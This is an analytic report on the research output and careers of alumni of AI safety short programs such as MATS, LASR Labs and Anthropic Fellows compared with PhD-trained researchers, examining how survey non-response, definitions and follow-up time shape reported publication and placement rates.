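# Research Output and Careers of Short-Program Alumni and PhD-Trained AI Safety Researchers

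## The two training routes and who belongs to each

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Two common ways into the field are a doctorate (PhD) and a short program. A PhD usually takes four to six years at a university under a faculty supervisor. A short program is a research fellowship, camp or course in AI safety that lasts from a few weeks to about a year and awards no degree. In this report, "fellow" means anyone admitted to a short program, including those the programs call scholars, mentees or participants.

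Employers, funders and people planning a career have reason to compare what the two groups publish and where they end up working, but no published study appears to do so directly. Most of the available data come from programs that survey their own alumni, many of whom also have a PhD or are working on one.

### The doctoral route

A doctoral student joins a university department and works toward a dissertation, which a committee of academics examines. In the United States, the first year or two usually includes coursework and exams. In machine learning, the dissertation often collects several papers the student has already published at conferences. The department or the supervisor's grants usually pay for tuition and a modest stipend, often in return for teaching.

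A PhD student can spend five years on a problem unrelated to AI safety and move into the field afterwards, so readers can tell from "PhD-trained" how long a person practiced research, but little about what they studied.

PhD admission rates vary widely by department. According to Ohio State University's *2024 recruitment highlights* (2024), the university's mathematics department admitted 119 of nearly 500 PhD applicants for autumn 2024, a rate of 24.1%. One year's rate in one mathematics department is a poor guide to admission to the machine learning groups where many safety researchers train.

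### The short programs

MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs fellows with established researchers in Berkeley and London and has 631 alumni. The AI company Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 to work on questions that its staff propose. At LASR Labs in London, fellows work in teams of three or four, and each team writes one paper. ARENA, also in London, is a machine learning engineering bootcamp for about 30 people. AI Safety Camp and SPAR run online and part-time. AI Safety Camp builds teams around projects that applicants suggest, while SPAR matches newcomers with mentors and had more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round.

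| Program | Length and hours | Money for the fellow | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (winter 2027) | 12 weeks at 40 hours; optional extension of 6–12 months | $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel; $7,680 a month in the extension | Research plan or proposal, then a poster at a symposium |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months at 40 hours | $3,850 a week (US rate, 2026 cohorts) | A public output such as a paper |
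| LASR Labs (winter 2027) | 13 weeks, full-time | £15,000 plus food and flights | A submitted paper |
| ARENA (autumn 2026) | 4–5 weeks, in person | No stipend; travel, housing and food covered | A one-week capstone project |
| AI Safety Camp (2026) | 3 months; at least 10 hours a week for project leads | No stipend funds when the call went out | Depends on the project |
| SPAR (spring 2026) | 3 months at 5–20 hours | None by default | Usually a paper or preprint |

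The pay entry for SPAR comes from *Mentor*, a 2025 listing that describes SPAR as a volunteer program with a mandatory midterm and final report. The Anthropic stipend comes from Anthropic's listing for its May and July 2026 cohorts.

Training hours vary widely between these programs. A SPAR fellow who works five hours a week for thirteen weeks trains for 65 hours. A MATS fellow trains for 480 hours before any extension, and an Anthropic fellow for close to 700.

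MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the optional extension, which makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. These figures are consistent, since if three quarters of fellows add 26 weeks to the initial 12, the average is 31.5 weeks, 62% of it in the extension. With twelve-month extensions, the average would be about 51 weeks. So the typical MATS alumnus has had seven months or more of funded research, which is closer to a year of doctoral work than "12-week program" implies. For autumn 2026, MATS cut the initial phase to ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month.

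Supervision during a short program can be as close as in a doctorate, or closer. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and a separate research manager meets most of them weekly to help with planning and stalled projects. SPAR mentors commit two to ten hours a week. At AI Safety Camp, though, a team leader may be only a year into a PhD. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the work. This avoids the months a doctoral student may spend looking for a question, but it makes the resulting paper weaker evidence that the fellow can find one.

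The programs expect different outputs, so the meaning of a missing paper depends on the program. A LASR fellow without a paper has fallen short of the program's stated goal, but ARENA doesn't ask for one, since its last week is a small project that builds on taught exercises. AI Safety Camp (2025) included a YouTube channel of short videos among its projects for the 2026 edition, and there is no reason to expect that team to appear in a publication count.

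Some of these programs are harder to enter than a doctorate, at least by acceptance rate. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, a little over 5%. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%. SPAR has no single rate, because people can apply to several projects at once. SPAR's *Advice for applying* lists fall 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. ARENA, LASR Labs and Anthropic all test applicants' skills and interview them.

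A low admission rate is weak evidence that the admitted group is strong, though. Most people finish the initial MATS form in one to two hours, while a doctoral application usually requires transcripts, letters of recommendation and often a fee. An easy application attracts more people with little chance of admission, which lowers the rate without making the admitted group any better.

### Three questions that need different numbers

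People use the same alumni statistics to decide whom to hire, which training route to take and what to fund, but these decisions require different quantities. An invented example can show how these quantities differ.

Suppose a program receives 100 applications and admits ten people. A year later, six of the ten have published a paper, and so have nine of the 90 it turned away. That is 60% against 10%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Suppose also that four of the ten would have published without the program. What would have happened had they not taken part is called the *counterfactual*. The *program effect* is the difference between what participants achieved and what they would have achieved without the program, here 60% minus 40%, or 20 points. The remaining 30 points are a *selection effect*, a difference that comes from who applied or got in and not from the training. Because nobody can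 observe the counterfactual, a program's staff can honestly report the 60% and still not know whether the program contributed 20 points, 50 or none.

An employer choosing between an alumnus and a rejected applicant can count the full 50 points in the alumnus's favor, because the alumnus is probably the better hire whether the program taught its fellows well or only picked them well. But the program's name may add little if the employer can also read both candidates' code and papers.

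Only the 20 points matter to someone deciding whether to attend, since the applicant has the same talent whether or not they attend. Choosing between a short program and a doctorate requires estimating this effect for each route, for a person of that background. A fair comparison also sets five years of doctoral training against a few months of fellowship plus whatever the person would do with the remaining four years or more. A person can also do both, and a current doctoral student may just be deciding whether to step away from the PhD for one summer.

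A funder needs to know both the program's effect and its price. The program added two published researchers, so if its ten places cost $500,000, each additional published researcher cost $250,000. Dividing the budget by all six who published gives about $83,000 each, which makes the program look three times as cost-effective as it is.

The programs' costs vary widely. AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects in its 11th edition, on top of an estimated $21,000 in hand, or about $2,400 a project. Stipends for 40 projects would have raised the request to $300,000. For the next edition, Remmelt Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* put basic operating costs at up to $126,000. At MATS, the stipend and maximum compute budget for one technical fellow come to about $60,000 over 12 weeks, before housing, office space and staff. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* reports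 a grant of £230,010 to LASR, which would cover about fifteen stipends at the current rate and leave nothing for running the program. These costs alone don't show which program is better value. A camp project could have a much smaller effect than a MATS place and still be the better purchase, or the $2,400 could be wasted.

### People who belong to both groups

Comparing the two groups requires telling them apart, which is often impossible. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) responded. The highest degree was a PhD for 20% of respondents, a master's for 40%, and a bachelor's for 40%.

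Those figures count only finished degrees. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that 13% of fellows in the summer 2023 cohort held a PhD and another 10% were in a PhD program. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 48% of the 63 fellows were studying for a degree. Only 10% (about six people) held a PhD, but 28% (about eighteen) either held one or were working toward one.

The overlap is partly deliberate. MATS lists doctoral students and recent PhD graduates among the people it typically admits, and LASR Labs has admitted people with PhDs in chemistry and physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

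Some MATS alumni also start or resume graduate study after the program. One respondent to the 2024 survey had started graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research that came out of MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a doctoral project. A third was about to join Anthropic and would pause a PhD "for the foreseeable future." If the Imperial project becomes a paper, it will count toward the publications of both MATS alumni and doctoral students. Both counts would be correct, but they can't be compared as the output of two separate kinds of training.

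For some fellows, the alternative to MATS was PhD research. One member of the winter 2023–24 cohort said they would otherwise have done another fellowship or, failing that, PhD research. For this person, the program's effect is the difference between a season at MATS and a season of the doctorate, which is much narrower than the difference between training and no training.

The programs sometimes treat the routes as interchangeable. AI Safety Camp considers a person qualified to lead a research project after one year of a PhD, or after completing a program such as MATS or the camp itself. SPAR typically looks for mentors whose research experience matches that of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar." These are entry requirements set by busy organizers, not measurements, and they differ. The camp equates a finished program with one year of a PhD, while SPAR equates it with several.

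In a hand count of 647 public LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so about 13 must have done others both before and after.

The order in which people attend fellowships suggests whether a program tends to come early or late in the sequence. Among the 218 MATS profiles, 15.1% showed an earlier fellowship and 6.9% a later one. Among the 84 profiles for ERA, another fellowship, 9.5% showed an earlier one and 20.2% a later one, so ERA looks more like a feeder program. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

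The true share is probably higher than 21.5%, because the profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people are less likely to list a less selective program once they can list a more selective one. Adding up results across programs can therefore count the same person more than once. A researcher who went through ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS can appear in three sets of alumni statistics, and each program may count the same job as a success.

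### The education of applicants

MATS draws people from every stage of education, so a shift in who applies could change its alumni's record even if the program stayed the same. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers five cohorts, from 6.0 (summer 2024) to 10.0 (summer 2026). The last column of the table adds up the four education shares.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum |
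|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

From 6.0 to 9.0, the doctoral share rose at every step, from 20% to 28%, and the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then appears to drop to 8%.

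That last figure is unreliable because the shares for 10.0 add up to only 75%. The table gives no education level for the other quarter of applicants, about 550 people. MATS left blank answers out of its breakdown, and a changed application form or a coding error could have produced many of them. The "no college" share also drops to zero in this cohort, after four cohorts at 2%, which looks more like a change in how answers were recorded than in who applied. The true doctoral share is between 8%, if none of the missing applicants were doctoral, and 33%, if all of them were. The upper figure would be the highest of the five cohorts.

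In MATS's own figures, the bachelor's share never grew, and the doctoral share grew until the one cohort with a quarter of its data missing. The conclusion MATS wrote under the table, that the bachelor's share had grown and the doctoral share had "shrunk modestly," is therefore unreliable. The figures for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 are a better guide, but MATS doesn't say whether "Doctoral" includes people still enrolled. Among the winter 2023–24 fellows, the doctoral share was 10% without enrolled students and 28% with them.

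### How the definition can reverse a result

Suppose a study follows 100 short-program alumni and records who published a conference paper in the past two years. It wants to compare those who are PhD-trained with those who are not. These numbers are invented:

| Doctoral status | People | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a PhD | 20 | 10 |
| Enrolled in a PhD now | 20 | 16 |
| Started a PhD and left or paused | 10 | 2 |
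| Never started one | 50 | 30 |

The pattern is plausible because enrolled students are under pressure to publish. Some graduates have moved to jobs that reward other things, and some students who left without finishing joined companies that keep their research private.

One rule counts people as PhD-trained only if they hold the degree. Under this rule, 10 of the 20 PhD-trained people published (50%), compared with 48 of the 80 people without PhDs (60%).

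Adding those currently enrolled brings the PhD-trained group to 26 of 40 (65%) and lowers the rest to 32 of 60 (53%). The PhD-trained group now leads by 12 percentage points.

If the doctoral group includes everyone who ever started a PhD, its rate is 28 of 50 (56%), compared with 30 of 50 (60%) for those who never started one, which reverses the order of the two groups again.

The same 58 people published in all three versions. Reporting only one version could mislead readers about which group publishes more, even if the choice of rule is defensible, so anyone comparing the two routes has to state the rule and the date on which they checked each person's status. The MATS alumnus who planned to pause a PhD for a job at Anthropic is PhD-trained under the broadest rule but not under the narrowest. Under the middle rule, that person's classification may depend on whether the pause had begun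 when the study took its count.

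## Counting what short-program alumni publish

Even when it is clear who belongs to each group, short programs differ in what they count as a publication, so two of them can report nearly the same percentage and mean different things by it.

### What counts as a publication

Alumni publish in four main forms. The quickest is a forum post, often on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers share early results. A preprint is a full paper posted online without waiting for peer review. A workshop paper is submitted to a small event held alongside a conference, where the organizers usually review submissions lightly. A main-conference paper must pass review by several people, and the most important machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

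Adding workshop papers to main-conference papers can more than double a count. UBC Computer Science (2026) announced 21 papers at ICLR 2026, nine in the main program and twelve in workshops. The department reports that ICLR accepted 5,355 of nearly 20,000 submissions that year, or about 27%.

MATS uses a broader definition. Its research page lists essays beside papers, including an essay on how to distribute wealth once AI does most of the work, and a website where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) present a model for forecasting AI capabilities. Its page about an early cohort, *Summer 2022*, lists a LessWrong post called "SolidGoldMagikarp" with 18 citations next to a paper with 144. The page dates the post to April 2026, though it came out in early 2023, so these lists are a poor guide to how soon fellows publish.

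The count also depends on which authors get credit. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper on chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and MATS lists one of them, second author Meg Tong, as a fellow. The paper counts for Tong if any author gets credit, but not if only first authors do. Another 2023 paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, has seven authors, three of them fellows. It adds one to a count of papers but three to a count of people who have published.

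A count also depends on when the fellow did the work. A paper from two years after the program is better evidence of what the fellow can do without a mentor than one written during it. MATS has asked alumni about research they published during the program or since, but Anthropic reports only work from the fellowship.

Finally, papers take time to appear. ICLR usually takes submissions in September and announces decisions in January, so a fellow who finishes a project in August may wait five months to learn whether the paper was accepted. Anyone who counts conference papers before then will miss it.

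### MATS's 2024 alumni survey

MATS's 2024 survey is the program's most detailed public account of its alumni's output. According to MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common type, at 45%.

If 45% is a share of respondents, then 23% had published something but not on LessWrong. Many of the 45% may have written both a post and a paper, so the share who had published anything other than a LessWrong post could be as low as 23% or as high as 68%. Calling all 68% "published" is fair in a field where researchers do much of their thinking on forums, but a university hiring committee would probably count fewer.

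The low response rate adds more uncertainty. Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) responded, and about 49 of those (68%) had published. If none of the 85 or so who did not respond had published, the rate for all alumni would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true rate was probably below 68%, because alumni with a paper to report have more reason to answer a survey about their achievements.

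Respondents had also had very different amounts of time to publish. Their programs ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, so some had been out of their program for two years and others for well under one.

### The publication tracker

A tracker that lists nearly every fellow avoids much of the response problem. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* compiles such a tracker to test whether application data predict who publishes.

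The page is one of 31 analyses of MATS data, dated May 10, 2026, on a bare website separate from MATS's own. The site names no author, but the author probably works for or with MATS. MATS's overview of the analyses uses the first person to recommend changes to the next admissions round, and the analyses draw on application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider would be unlikely to have.

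The written takeaways don't always match the tables. One example is the earlier mistake about applicants' education. Another is the takeaway on how alumni think MATS helped them, which places professional connections and a stronger resume ahead of skill development. The table shows 32 mentions of skill development, 30 of a stronger resume and 24 of connections. The tables are the safer source, so every figure from this analysis below comes from them.

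The tracker splits each cohort in two, such as 5.0 and 5.1. The ".1" marks the extension phase, which for MATS 5.1 ran from April to July 2024. The tracker lists each fellow once, under the latest cohort they joined, so the ".0" rows contain people who did not go on to an extension. The table below shows how many fellows in each group had at least one publication by May 2026.

| Round | Main phase only | Extension |
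|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 (winter 2025) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Total | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

Across these four rounds, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had published. The tracker doesn't distinguish among forum posts, preprints and conference papers, or between first authors and other authors.

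In the next cohort, 9.0, only 12 of 87 fellows (14%) had a publication. They had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for 6.0, so the analysis warns against comparing the raw rates. The 9.0 row also still includes the fellows who will go on to an extension, because they don't have a separate row yet. In each earlier round, the extension group published more.

Adding the 9.0 cohort to the total would lower the overall rate from 69% to 56%, even though no earlier fellow's record had changed. A program that grows quickly will always have many recent alumni, so its overall publication rate can fall even if each cohort does as well as the last.

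Citations depend even more on how much time has passed. The mean per fellow was 41.7 in cohort 5.0 and 45.9 in 5.1, but 0.9 in 8.0 and 2.2 in 9.0. The newest cohort's small lead over 8.0 probably means little, because its 87 fellows had about 190 citations in total, and one popular paper could receive that many.

The tracker seems close to complete for recent rounds. It lists 96 fellows from summer 2025, while MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the cohort at 98. It lists 73 from winter 2025, compared with MATS's figure of about 80, but only 51 of the 63 people MATS admitted for winter 2023–24. The gap is wider for older rounds, possibly because some early fellows returned later and are now listed under a newer cohort.

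The author describes the tracker as having 584 entries, but the rows add up to 382 fellows. The most likely reason is that people who did both phases have an entry for each. That would explain 179 of the 202 extra entries, and fellows who returned for another round could explain the rest.

### Do extensions lead to more papers?

Of the fellows who stayed for an extension, 75% had published, compared with 59% of those who did only the main phase. If anything, this pooled gap of about 15 points understates the difference, because the extension group includes more recent fellows, who have had less time to publish. Round 8 accounts for 42% of the extension group and 18% of the main-phase group. Within the four rounds, the gaps are 22, 32, 10 and 15 points, which average about 20.

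Some of this is probably a real effect. According to MATS's retrospective on the 2024 extension, almost all participants felt they had only begun to gain momentum in the ten-week main phase and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced work that others could assess. The extension provides four more months of funded research, which should help participants finish papers.

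But fellows choose whether to apply for the extension, and MATS chooses among the applicants. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, and they needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a strong research plan. In more recent cohorts, it has accepted roughly 80% of applicants. A fellow whose early experiments are going well is more likely to want more time, win the mentor's support and write a convincing plan. That fellow is also more likely to publish even without an extension.

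Fellows who leave after the main phase may also have other plans. Someone who moves into policy or joins a company that keeps its research private will look unproductive in the tracker. It would be fairer to compare the 36 accepted applicants with the 14 whom MATS rejected, since all 50 wanted to continue. Even then, the accepted group would have had stronger plans, and 14 people are too few for a precise estimate.

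In a follow-up about five months after the extension ended, the retrospective found that around 75% of participants had published in some form, whether a paper, a forum post or code. That is almost the same as the tracker's 76% for cohort 5.1, although only 18 of the 36 participants took part in the follow-up.

The MATS retrospective gives inconsistent figures for how many of the cohort published peer-reviewed work. In one place, 57% is the share of those who published whose work was accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the whole cohort. In another, 57% is the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. Eight of 14 people is 57%, and 14 is close to 75% of the 18 respondents, so the 43% figure looks more likely.

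### MATS's 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The May 2026 analysis covers 106 of them, from cohort 4.0 onward, and reports percentages for each cohort. Based on those percentages, about 68 respondents (64%) had a publication since MATS and about 35 (33%) had a paper at a top-tier conference.

The 33% is the best available figure for how many MATS alumni publish at the main conferences, but respondents decided for themselves what counted as top-tier. The figure also doesn't distinguish first authors from other co-authors.

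Many of the respondents had had little time to publish. Of the 106, 33 belonged to the summer 2025 cohort and answered either during the program or within about six weeks of its closing symposium on August 22. Twelve of them (36%) reported a publication and six (18%) reported a top-tier paper, compared with 77% and 40% of the 73 respondents from earlier cohorts.

In the tracker, 57 of the 96 summer 2025 fellows (59%) had a publication by May 2026. The extra nine months are the most likely reason for most of the rise from 36%, though the two groups are not the same people.

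A rough comparison of the survey with the tracker suggests that alumni who publish are somewhat more likely to respond. In cohorts 5.0 to 7.1, 49 of 63 survey respondents (78%) had published, against 146 of 199 fellows (73%) in the tracker. The tracker figures are more recent, so they should be higher if the respondents were typical. Respondents may also have counted forum posts that the tracker leaves out, which would raise the survey figure.

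There is no tracker of top-tier papers to check the survey against. About 96 respondents came from cohorts 5.0 to 8.1, roughly a third of the 295 fellows the tracker lists for those cohorts, and about 32 of them (33%) reported a top-tier paper. If nobody else in those cohorts had one, the share would be 11%, so the true figure in autumn 2025 was probably between 11% and 33%. The survey could also understate the share, because the analysis treats a blank answer as a "no."

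A MATS director said in 2026 that an updated impact analysis was in preparation. MATS does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2024 alumni survey is the latest that MATS itself has written up.

### Total citations and the h-index

On its website in late November 2026, MATS reported more than 215 research publications in four years, over 17,000 citations and an organizational h-index of 59.

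In June 2026, a call for applicants on DMANET (2026), a mailing list for researchers in algorithms and discrete mathematics, put these totals at more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations. Citations had grown by 38% in under six months, and papers by perhaps 7%. Unless MATS changed how it counts, most of the new citations must have gone to papers that already existed. A citation total can therefore keep rising even if current fellows publish nothing.

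The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. MATS's h-index of 59 means that 59 of its about 215 papers have at least 59 citations each, and the other roughly 156 have at most 59. The mean is about 79 citations per paper, so at least 72% of the papers are below average, because the most-cited papers pull the mean up.

The h-index is a crude measure of a single researcher's sustained output, but an organization's h-index mostly reflects its size. If each fellow in a program writes exactly one paper and each paper gets 100 citations, the program has an h-index of 50 with 50 fellows and 100 with 100 fellows. Every fellow has a personal h-index of 1 in both cases.

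MATS's total includes all of the sycophancy paper's citations, although only one of the paper's 19 authors is listed as a fellow. Counting them all is reasonable if the aim is to show that MATS fellows contribute to influential research, but it doesn't show how much of that research they did.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of how many people publish. MATS has 631 alumni and 215 publications, or about one publication for every three alumni, but in the tracker, more than two-thirds of fellows from rounds 5 to 8 had published. Both figures can be right, because fellows often share a paper and the tracker may include later work that MATS doesn't list as its own.

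### Conference papers from LASR Labs

LASR Labs gives more detail about venues than MATS does. It reports that four of its five groups got papers into NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference in 2023. In 2024, NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its papers. Most machine learning workshops let authors submit the same work elsewhere, so some of those papers may have reached a main conference later.

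The spring 2025 cohort did better. LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS accepted half of the cohort's papers. In a later call, it listed three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one that the organizers chose for a talk, and a best paper award at an ICML workshop. If those three are the accepted half, the cohort wrote six papers.

The 50% acceptance rate is well above ICLR's 27% in 2026, but it comes from only six papers. If each had a 27% chance, three or more would get in about one time in five. LASR also chose which results to put in its recruitment posts, and a program with several cohorts will naturally mention its best cohort.

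These figures count papers, and each LASR paper is written by a team of three or four, so three NeurIPS papers give nine to twelve people a main-conference publication within months of starting. LASR looks very productive if we count the people who have published, but dividing each paper among its authors gives about a quarter to a third of a paper per person. A doctoral student who leads a paper with a supervisor gets a larger share, so the counting method could determine which route appears to produce more.

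### Anthropic's changing figure

Anthropic does not break down its fellows' papers by venue. When it announced the program, Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work for six months and aimed for each to write a paper as first or joint first author. This is a stricter goal than most programs set, but Anthropic has not said how many fellows met it.

Anthropic has published a looser figure, which has changed over time. In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later description, on the University of Chicago's website, gives the 80% figure for only "one of our earlier cohorts." By autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 65% of its 200-plus fellows had published work from the fellowship.

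The drop doesn't necessarily mean later fellows did worse, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. On the other hand, "published work" may cover more than papers, since Anthropic's examples include an open-source method for tracing how a language model reaches its output.

Follow-up time could also explain the whole difference. The program has grown quickly, and Anthropic does not say whether the 200 include people who are still in it. If 37 of the 200 fellows had not yet had time to publish, and 80% of the other 163 had published, the rate for all 200 would be 65%.

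## Counting where short-program alumni work

Programs also report what share of their alumni go on to work in AI safety, usually between 70% and 90%. These figures are harder to check than publication figures because many alumni's jobs aren't public.

A *placement* is a job or research post that someone holds after training. To calculate a placement rate, a program has to decide what work counts as AI safety, when to check, which alumni to include and where to get the information. Few programs explain all four choices.

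### How the definition changes the rate

A small MATS follow-up shows how much career counts depend on the definitions used. In December 2024, MATS also asked the 18 fellows in its extension follow-up about their careers. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, three worked at established organizations, and one had co-founded a new organization. Another was building skills in industry outside AI safety, and three had not found jobs.

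| What counts as a placement | Fellows | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A job at an established organization | 3 | 17% |
| The above, or co-founding an organization | 4 | 22% |
| Any of the above, or independent research | 10 | 56% |
| Any of the above, or a PhD | 14 | 78% |

Even the first row's figure may be too high. MATS lists only one person (6%) at a technical safety organization. One fellow had taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models).

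MATS reported that 61% of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The total of 83% is higher than any row of the table, but it leaves out the other 18 fellows, half the cohort. If none of them worked full-time on safety, the 61% would fall to 31%.

Whether to count independent research depends on what the rate is for. A researcher living on a grant may do the same work as an employee, so a funder who wants to know how many people work on AI safety should count both. Someone who wants to know whether a program leads to a steady job should leave out independent researchers. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

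Some fellows return to a doctorate they had already started, so their PhD study isn't a new placement. Counting a PhD as a placement also confuses any comparison with the doctoral route, because the same years of study would count as an outcome of the short program but as training in the doctoral route.

Further fellowships are the least secure kind of placement. About one in ten fellows in each MATS cohort has done MATS before, and one respondent to the 2024 survey described their current work as a project at AI Safety Camp. Someone in a second program may be doing full-time safety research on the day of the survey and need a job three months later. If a program counts them as placed, its placement rate can rise when other programs expand, even if no employer hires anyone.

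The date of a count matters because early careers change quickly. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* profiles Johannes Treutlein, who took part in summer 2022, then started a PhD at UC Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. He would appear as a doctoral student in a 2023 count and as a lab employee in a 2025 one.

Programs can ask alumni where they work or look them up. Looking them up avoids unanswered surveys, but public information goes out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists one former fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but her profile higher on the same page lists Microsoft. ERA names 27 alumni and their employers out of more than 200 fellows and gives no placement rate.

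### What MATS alumni were doing in 2024

The 2024 survey is still the clearest breakdown of what MATS alumni do. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or control (limiting the harm AI systems can do if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

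Those percentages correspond to about 35 people, 21 people and one person. The other 15 or so were doing something else. They may include a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

The 49% includes interns, so it is not quite an employment rate. MATS also asked about job applications, and 54% of respondents had advanced past a first round of interviews since the program. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is at most about 25 people, or 35% of all respondents, and some of their jobs may have been outside safety. So at least ten of the 35 people working or interning in alignment either found their positions another way or didn't give details.

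MATS adds the 49% and the 29% to get its headline figure of 78%, or about 56 people. About 85 alumni did not respond. The last two columns below show the share of all alumni doing each kind of work if none of these 85 did it and if all of them did.

| Current work | Respondents | If no non-respondent does it | If every non-respondent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 35 (49%) | 22% | 76% |
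| Independent alignment research | 21 (29%) | 13% | 68% |
| Either of these | 56 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| Job or internship in capabilities | 1 (1.4%) | 0.6% | 55% |

The true share doing alignment work was therefore between 36% and 90%. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If the non-respondents did alignment work at half the rate of the respondents, the figure for all alumni would be 57%.

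### Moves into capabilities work

Some people worry that safety programs train staff for the teams that make AI more powerful. The 1.4% that MATS reported is low, but missing answers can badly distort the measured rate of a rare outcome. If only one in ten of the 85 non-respondents had gone into capabilities work, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, four times the reported figure.

MATS first published this figure as 7%, or five people, and later corrected it. Two of the five had finished the program too late for the survey's scope, and two others had answered after the cutoff date. Including the two late answers would give three out of 74, or 4%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late.

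The three people's own job descriptions show how loose the category is. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a startup incubator and described the work as "AI safety-boosting startups." Alumni on safety teams at the large AI companies generally put themselves under alignment. A reader who thinks any job at such a company speeds up capabilities would get a higher figure, but MATS did not publish how many respondents worked there.

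A MATS staff member has since said, based on the program's career data, that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. That would mean about 11% of the alumni in either kind of job work on capabilities, compared with one person in 36, or 3%, in the 2024 survey. The later ratio is probably more accurate if it is based on records that cover more of the alumni, but MATS has not published the numbers behind it.

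### MATS's newer placement figures

In a call for its summer 2026 program, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. In another call for the same program, MATS gave the figure as about 80% of alumni, without the cutoff. The cutoff matters because it limits the count to people who have had at least a year to find work.

By autumn 2026, the figure on MATS's website was 75% of alumni, with no graduation-date cutoff. That is possible without anyone having left the field. For example, if half of the 631 alumni graduated before 2025 and 80% of them still work in the field, a rate of 70% among the other half would give 75% overall.

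The newer figures may be more reliable than the 2024 survey. When MATS published that survey, its staff said they were separately researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% and 75% come from that research, non-response matters much less, but MATS doesn't explain its method. The latest figure also covers "AI alignment, transparency, and security," while the 2024 figure covered only alignment research, so the similar percentages don't show that the placement rate has held steady.

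MATS also names 24 organizations that have hired its alumni, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to small nonprofits, along with four academic groups, but it doesn't say how many alumni each has hired. Neither MATS nor any other program covered here appears to have published placement rates by employer or by time since the program, so readers can't tell whether alumni leave the field after two or three years.

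The 2025 alumni survey seems to fill part of this gap. The table in MATS's May 2026 analysis lists the share of each cohort at an "AI safety org" and the share at a "frontier lab." The frontier lab column does not appear to measure employment. Its figures run from 50% to 100%, which would be remarkably high employment rates.

The columns almost certainly don't show where respondents work. As headcounts, they put about 101 of the 106 respondents at a safety organization and about 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Some overlap is possible if safety teams inside the labs count as safety organizations, but the figures for individual cohorts don't make sense either. All 18 respondents who had stayed on after the summer 2025 program are listed at a frontier lab, although they were only starting their extension when they answered. All four respondents from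 the spring 2024 extension are also listed at one. Most fellows in that extension had hoped to join a frontier lab, but five months after it, MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did.

Neither column can be used as a placement rate, because the analysis doesn't define them and a coding error could explain their values. The written summary also gives a different range for people at safety organizations, "50–80%+," while the table gives 83% to 100%.

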